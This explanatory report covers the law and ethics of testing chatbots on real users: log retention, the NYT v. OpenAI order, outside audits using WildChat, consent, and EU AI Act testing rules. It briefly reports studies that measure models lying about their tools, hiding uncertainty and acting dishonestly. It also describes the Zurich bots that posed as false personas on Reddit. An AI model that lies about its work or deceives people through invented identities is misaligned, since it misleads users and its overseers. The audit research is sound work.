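Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. The limit doesn't apply to truly anonymous data, so companies have a strong reason to anonymise their logs. Anthropic's appendix cites three criteria for anonymity from draft European guidelines: no combination of details may be unique to one person, nobody may be able to match the data to records about the same person elsewhere, and the data mustn't support a specific conclusion about an individual. A conversation could easily fail all three even with the names removed.

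A lawsuit can force a company to keep conversations it would otherwise delete. In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI for copying its articles to train models. On May 13, 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" (OpenAI, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al Entry 598*, 2025). The Decoder reports that the judge saw reason to believe deletion could destroy evidence. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices and conflicted with the GDPR, but a district judge affirmed it on June 26 (Gülen, *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats*, 2025).

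The order covered chats that users had deleted. It also covered business customers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface, unless they had a zero-retention agreement. If the order had covered the support company, deleting its own logs wouldn't have removed OpenAI's copy. The obligation to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025. That October, OpenAI said it would still hold some data from April to September 2025, and that only a small legal and security team could open it.

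In November 2025 the court separately ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) says they were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded those of business customers. In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it knew of no court that had ordered anyone to hand over personal information on this scale. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025), the Times replied that no user's privacy was at risk, because the sample was anonymised and a protective order restricted its use. The district judge upheld the order to hand over the conversations in January 2026.

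Both sides had a point, because removing names doesn't make 20 million conversations anonymous, and a protective order does limit who can search them. Ryan Kriger, a law lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, argued that a company that cared about privacy wouldn't have collected so much. The court could demand conversations almost three years old only because OpenAI had kept them.

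In July 2026 the Times and other news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing its tools for searching them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They also said OpenAI had made the data it handed over unfit for analysis, according to Darth Sahara's *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (2026). OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting users, 24matins reports in *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). As of November 2, 2026, the judge had not decided the main copyright question, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

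The case gives the support company good reason to write a deletion schedule before any dispute arises, and to be able to suspend it for particular records. It also shows that a promise to delete conversations needs an exception for legal orders.

### What outsiders can test

Researchers outside an AI company usually have to rely on what it publishes or on public collections of chats. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a third option. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR wrote their own questions, and Anthropic used Clio to apply each set to about 250,000 conversations. The teams received only the resulting groups, and were free to publish findings that Anthropic disliked.

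The researchers couldn't read the conversations to check the groups. They first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT's models in 2023 and 2024. Some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat's conversations are more often casual or creative.

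WildChat also lets outsiders run a version of OpenAI's deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 of its conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final answers. They compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

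An independent auditor could therefore tell roughly which of a chatbot's faults are common and which are rare. If the real rate is 20 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be about 8 or 49 in 100,000. That is accurate enough to distinguish a fault that affects 1 answer in 1,000 from one that affects 1 in 100,000, but not to confirm that a new model has halved the rate of a particular fault. Regenerating 100,000 answers at 2 cents each would cost $2,000, plus the cost of grading them.

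The method can also reveal faults specific to one model. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator about as often on WildChat as in real use. But prediction errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools, than in the others. A few very large errors may account for much of that ratio, but short chats from 2023 are clearly a poor substitute for long tasks with tools.

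Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar faults from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose much more for concealed uncertainty, where the final answer may give no sign that the model had doubts.

An auditor can also give the same messages to models from different companies, which can't share their private data with one another. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated test with invented conversations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. The judge was an OpenAI model, which may have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it also came from OpenAI.

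These error figures come from OpenAI's models, and WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models. An auditor can't assume the forecasts would be as accurate for another company's model until that company, or someone else with access to its logs, makes the same comparison.

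## When users must be told or asked

A customer who lets the support company study their old conversations has agreed to a use of data. If the company tests a new prompt on that customer, it goes beyond that agreement, even if nobody reads the conversation. Conversely, a customer who volunteers to try the new prompt may not want engineers to read the resulting conversation.

The law covers consent to the use of personal data in much more detail than consent to being experimented on. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) explains that in Europe, a company that relies on consent to use personal data can't get it through fine print or an opt-out. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) summarises the proposed DETOUR Act in the United States, which would have required online services to tell users about behavioural experiments, including A/B tests, and to get their consent.

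Reviewers sometimes settle whether a study protects people's data without settling whether those people would mind being in it. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* tested Covid-19 vaccination advertisements on Meta's platform in six countries. The university's review board let the researchers proceed without asking for consent because they saw only totals, not data about individuals. That reason addresses only privacy, though few people would probably mind being in an experiment with ordinary health advertisements.

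### The Claude Code planning test

In March 2026 the developer ramoz, a paying user of Claude Code, objected to an unannounced test of its plan mode, in which the model presents a plan before it changes any code. In *Anthropic, Do Not A/B Test My Workflow*, ramoz (2026) argued that such tests harm professionals when they alter a core part of their work, and asked for more transparency, more control over settings and a way to opt out.

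In an early version of the post, ramoz wrote, "This isn't a consumer app. Stop treating it like one." ramoz later revised the post to be fairer to Anthropic, writing that A/B testing isn't inherently wrong, but still objected to silent tests on a paid tool and wanted to be able to opt out.

The post attributes a week of worsening results to the test, which may be only partly right, because Anthropic had also lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort nine days before the post. Users who know about neither change can't tell their effects apart or work around either one. The effort change also shows the danger of not testing, since it reached everyone who kept the default. A randomized comparison might have exposed the problem while some users still had the old setting.

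### The Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They wanted to know whether AI could change people's minds, and they didn't tell the readers or the moderators. According to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*, the researchers said they had used 13 accounts, though other reports mention dozens.

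The bots made more than a thousand comments. They posed as a trauma counselor, a survivor of sexual assault and a Black critic of the Black Lives Matter movement, among others (404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*). A separate bot scanned users' profiles to help tailor the arguments to them (Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on Reddit*). Before posting the comments, the researchers read them to screen out harmful or unethical content (Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*), but they evidently allowed the false trauma counselor.

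The researchers eventually emailed the moderators. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes the researchers' apology for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments, and their argument that the topic was important enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules". Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the moderators told the forum's 3.8 million users about the study in late April 2025.

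The moderators compared the study with research by OpenAI, which had used what people wrote on the same forum "without experimenting on non-consenting human subjects" (Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025)). The Zurich team intervened in users' conversations and lied to them. The lying made its study harder to defend than an ordinary A/B test.

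Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment", and the company issued formal legal demands (404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Reddit also banned the accounts. The researchers replied that they had ethics approval and that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning. The university also promised to investigate and to review how it assesses such studies.

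The researchers decided not to publish their results. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that the AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than people's. Without a published study, outsiders can't properly check that figure or tell how much of the effect came from the arguments and how much from the false identities.

### The case for testing without telling

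A company that doesn't test a change will often release it to everyone, also without asking. Suppose the support company's new prompt raises the complaint rate from 2.0% to 2.1%. An equal-split A/B test causes about 314 extra complaints in total and then ends. An untested release causes 200 a day, perhaps for months, and exceeds the test's total by the second evening.

Similarly, *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* suggests that in medicine, comparing minor changes to usual care may count as quality improvement instead of research, especially when hospitals would make the changes anyway. The risk in an ordinary A/B test is also usually small, because the versions often differ only in wording or format.

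Telling users about a test can also distort its results. A customer who knows that an answer comes from an experimental assistant may look for mistakes in it or blame the experiment for a late parcel.

These arguments apply only if the company would otherwise release the change and either version is acceptable. The Zurich study met neither condition. The university had no plan to run bots on the forum outside the study, and a false account of sexual assault would be unacceptable whether or not anyone was measuring its effect.

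The arguments are also weaker when a mistake has serious consequences for the user. A clumsy reply about a parcel wastes a minute, but a bad plan from a coding assistant can waste a day's paid work, and the person paying for the tool may have no practical way to stop using it mid-project. Someone who asks a chatbot for help in a crisis may not be able to judge the answer. For sensitive or possibly deceptive tests, *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends asking for consent or, if advance notice would ruin the test, explaining the test to participants afterwards.

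### Do people object to experiments or to what they contain?

In 2019, Meyer and colleagues reported that people object to experiments that compare two policies, even when they accept either policy. Participants rated one policy, the other, or an experiment that assigned the two at random. One scenario concerned rewarding teachers with either bonuses or extra vacation days. On average, participants rated the experiment below both policies. The finding became known as experiment aversion.

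Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, pointed out that comparing an experiment's average rating with the average ratings of the policies it tests can mislead. Suppose 5% of customers object to short answers and a different 5% object to long ones. Then 10% may object to a test of the two, even though none of them minds experiments. The fair comparison is between each person's rating of the experiment and that person's rating of the policy they like less.

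Each of Meyer's participants had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to pair different people's ratings artificially. They asked 99 new people to rate both policies, found a correlation of 0.33 between the two ratings, and paired the old ratings to reproduce that correlation. Across seven of the nine scenarios, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the less acceptable policies, so the aversion disappeared. Meyer's team disputed the claim that this fixed a problem in their analysis.

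The aversion persisted in the other two scenarios, which were medical. In one, a hospital director tests posters against badges as reminders of how to prevent deadly infections. In the other, a doctor gives half the patients one blood-pressure drug and half another. Dietvorst and colleagues think the descriptions explain the result, because only the experiments make the director appear to withhold a possibly life-saving measure for no reason, and the doctor seem unsure how to treat patients and perhaps to be running an illegal trial. But a real patient would notice these things too, so the objection may be reasonable even if it isn't to randomisation.

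*Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2019) reports six studies in which people accepted a corporate experiment whenever they accepted every policy it tested, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and a lack of consent. When people found a policy unacceptable, they also found the experiment unacceptable, but less so than the policy itself.

Researchers continued to disagree about whether people are generally averse to experiments. In 2020 Heck, Chabris, Watts and Meyer reported that people object to experiments comparing policies even when they approve of the policies themselves. In 2023 Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis found the same aversion when they repeated one of the original studies exactly, but their six further studies with altered scenarios found no general aversion. Elbæk called the original studies "far too narrow for a generalised claim" (Aarhus BSS's *Researchers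 dismantle research bomb*).

Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the altered studies changed too many things at once. Participants judged several hospitals instead of one doctor, on six measures instead of one, and in the past tense. Some of the measures still showed the aversion. They add that the longer descriptions may have made people less attentive.

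The effect therefore seems real in some medical scenarios, but a general dislike of experiments seems doubtful. The support company could sensibly start by checking whether customers would accept each version if everyone got it. That check would have ruled out the Zurich bots. It doesn't fully answer ramoz, who also wanted a choice. Nearly all this evidence also comes from people judging imaginary cases rather than from people who have just learned they were in a test.

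### EU rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires consent for some real-world tests, but only of systems it treats as high-risk. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) lists systems used in education, hiring, credit scoring, public administration and medicine among these. The Act defines a real-world test as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Companies generally don't have to follow the Act when they research a system before selling it, but *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) warns that this exemption doesn't cover real-world tests of high-risk systems.

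A company can run such a test inside a regulatory sandbox, a programme supervised by the authorities, or outside one under the EU AI Act's *Article 60*. The main conditions of Article 60 are these:

| Condition | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Approved plan | Submit a plan of the test's aims, methods, participants, places, duration and monitoring to the national market surveillance authority. Silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless national law rules that out. |
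| Registration | Enter the test in an EU database under a unique number. Tests in law enforcement and migration go into a non-public section. |
| Time limit | Finish within six months. The company can extend the test once, by up to six months, if it tells the authority beforehand and explains why. |
| Consent | Get each participant's informed consent. Police systems are exempt if asking would make the test impossible, but then the test must not harm anyone and the company must delete the personal data afterwards. |
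| Withdrawal | Let participants leave at any time, without a reason or any disadvantage, and have their personal data deleted. |
| Reversibility | Make sure that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. |
| Oversight | Put qualified people in charge, report serious incidents, and fix the cause or stop the test. |

The EU AI Act's *Article 61* requires a company to tell participants the purpose of the test, its expected length, any inconvenience, their right to refuse or leave, and how to have a decision reversed. The company must also date and document their consent and give them a copy. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141* states that this consent is distinct from consent to the use of personal data, so a company may need both.

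Suppose an employer wants to test a language model for ranking job applicants before the model goes on the market. Applicants must be able to refuse without hurting their chances, and the employer must be able to discard the ranking. Many applicants may still agree because they fear that refusing will count against them. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) makes the general point that consent alone can't correct an unequal relationship. The employer could reduce the pressure by keeping recruiters from seeing who refused.

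Companies don't have to run a real-world test. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act into questions for developers of hiring systems, including how those who skip the test validated their system instead.

### The 2026 amendment

Article 60 originally covered only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended it to high-risk AI in products, such as medical devices, that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Section A of Annex I.

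The amendment also added *Article 60a* to the EU AI Act, a separate rule for products in Section B, which include aircraft, cars and now machinery. Each member state may decide whether to allow real-world tests of these products. If it does, it must set up a framework, notify the European Commission, and require a plan that the company and the responsible authority agree on. The rules on consent, withdrawal and the six-month limit still apply. But Article 60a doesn't require the test to be registered in the EU database or the system's decisions to be reversible. The second requirement may have been left out because some decisions, such as a car's decision to brake, can't be reversed.

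The testing rules have applied since August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for products in Annex I. Until December 2, 2027, a company can put a hiring system on the market without meeting those duties, so some companies may prefer to launch early rather than apply for a supervised test.

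### Why most chatbot tests fall outside these rules

Article 60 doesn't cover the support company's A/B test. The list of high-risk uses doesn't include answering questions about parcels and refunds, or ordinary conversation with a chatbot. Article 60 also applies only to tests before a system goes on the market, and an A/B test usually compares two versions of a product that people already use.

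A change of purpose could make a system high-risk. A bank's assistant that tells customers when their cards will arrive isn't high-risk, but a new version that decides who gets credit could be. If so, the bank would need to follow Article 60 to test that version on real applicants before launch. An A/B test of a credit system already on the market would fall outside Article 60, though the Act's other duties for high-risk systems would apply once they take effect.

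Data-protection law applies to all these tests, whatever their risk class. It governs what the company may record and analyse, but it doesn't generally require the company to ask users before rewording an answer.

### What consent does to the measurement

If the company tests the new prompt only on volunteers, it can still assign them at random and measure the effect on volunteers correctly. The trouble comes when it applies the result to everyone else. If a share v of conversations comes from volunteers,

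measured effect − true average effect = (1 − v) × (effect on volunteers − effect on others)

Suppose volunteers account for 10% of conversations. They know the product well and like short answers, so the new prompt lowers their complaint rate by 0.2 percentage points. Other customers need the missing details, and their rate rises by 0.3 points. Across all conversations, the rate rises by 0.25 points, or 500 extra complaints a day, but a test on volunteers alone shows an improvement.

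Using volunteers causes an error only if they respond to the change of prompt differently from other people. If they simply complain less under both prompts, that difference cancels out. The test also takes ten times as long, because it has only a tenth of the traffic.

An opt-out distorts the result much less. If the customers who opt out beforehand account for 5% of conversations, and the prompt's effect on them differs from its effect on the rest by the same 0.5 points, the error is only 0.025 points.

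Withdrawal during the test is a bigger problem, because people are more likely to leave the version they dislike. Suppose each arm has 100,000 conversations, of which 2,000 draw complaints under the old prompt and 2,100 under the new one. If a tenth of those who complained about the new prompt withdraw and have their data deleted, its measured complaint rate falls from 2.1% to 1.89%, which is below the old prompt's 2%. The company should at least keep an anonymous count of withdrawals from each arm. If customers only switch back to the old prompt and leave their data in place, the company should still count them in their original arm.

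Telling users about a test has its own effect, which a third group can measure. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes a study of whether a warning about fact-checkers made US state legislators more truthful. Some legislators got the warning, some got no letter, and some were told only, in a neutral letter, that researchers were studying politicians' accuracy. The support company could give one group the old prompt without notice, another the old prompt with notice, and a third the new prompt with the same notice. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of the notice, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the new prompt on people who know about the test. But this design leaves one group uninformed, so the company can't use it where everyone must consent.

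### Notice, opt-outs, volunteers and review

Posting a permanent notice that the company tests changes would take almost no effort and wouldn't reveal which version a customer has. But customers could easily overlook it, and ramoz wouldn't have learned from it that plan mode in particular had changed. Publishing a list of finished tests would help users understand past problems without affecting the results, but it would come too late to prevent any harm.

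For paid professional tools, an opt-out is probably the best remedy, because it gives people what ramoz asked for and barely affects the measurement. The company could offer a stable version that changes only after a test has ended. It would have to maintain that version, and people who chose it would still get each change eventually.

Volunteers are most useful for finding faults early. *RealityTest* (2026), a UK government study of how people question an AI about its identity, obtained participants' written consent and paid them at least £12 an hour. Participants described how they would respond in imagined conversations. This works for collecting questions but wouldn't show how an angry customer reacts to a missing refund.

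Ethical review does not guarantee that an experiment is ethical. The Zurich team had approval, but Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, call its experiment unethical without question. They still want researchers to run open experiments that serve the public. A review is more likely to help if it considers both kinds of consent. The review board for *RealityTest*, for example, examined research ethics and data protection together.

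The support company could have someone outside the product team review any test that involves deception, vulnerable customers or decisions it can't reverse, with the power to require consent or forbid the test. It doesn't need a committee to approve small changes such as a reworded greeting. The new prompt would need this review if shorter answers might omit a warning about medicines or debt, but probably not if they only omit pleasantries.
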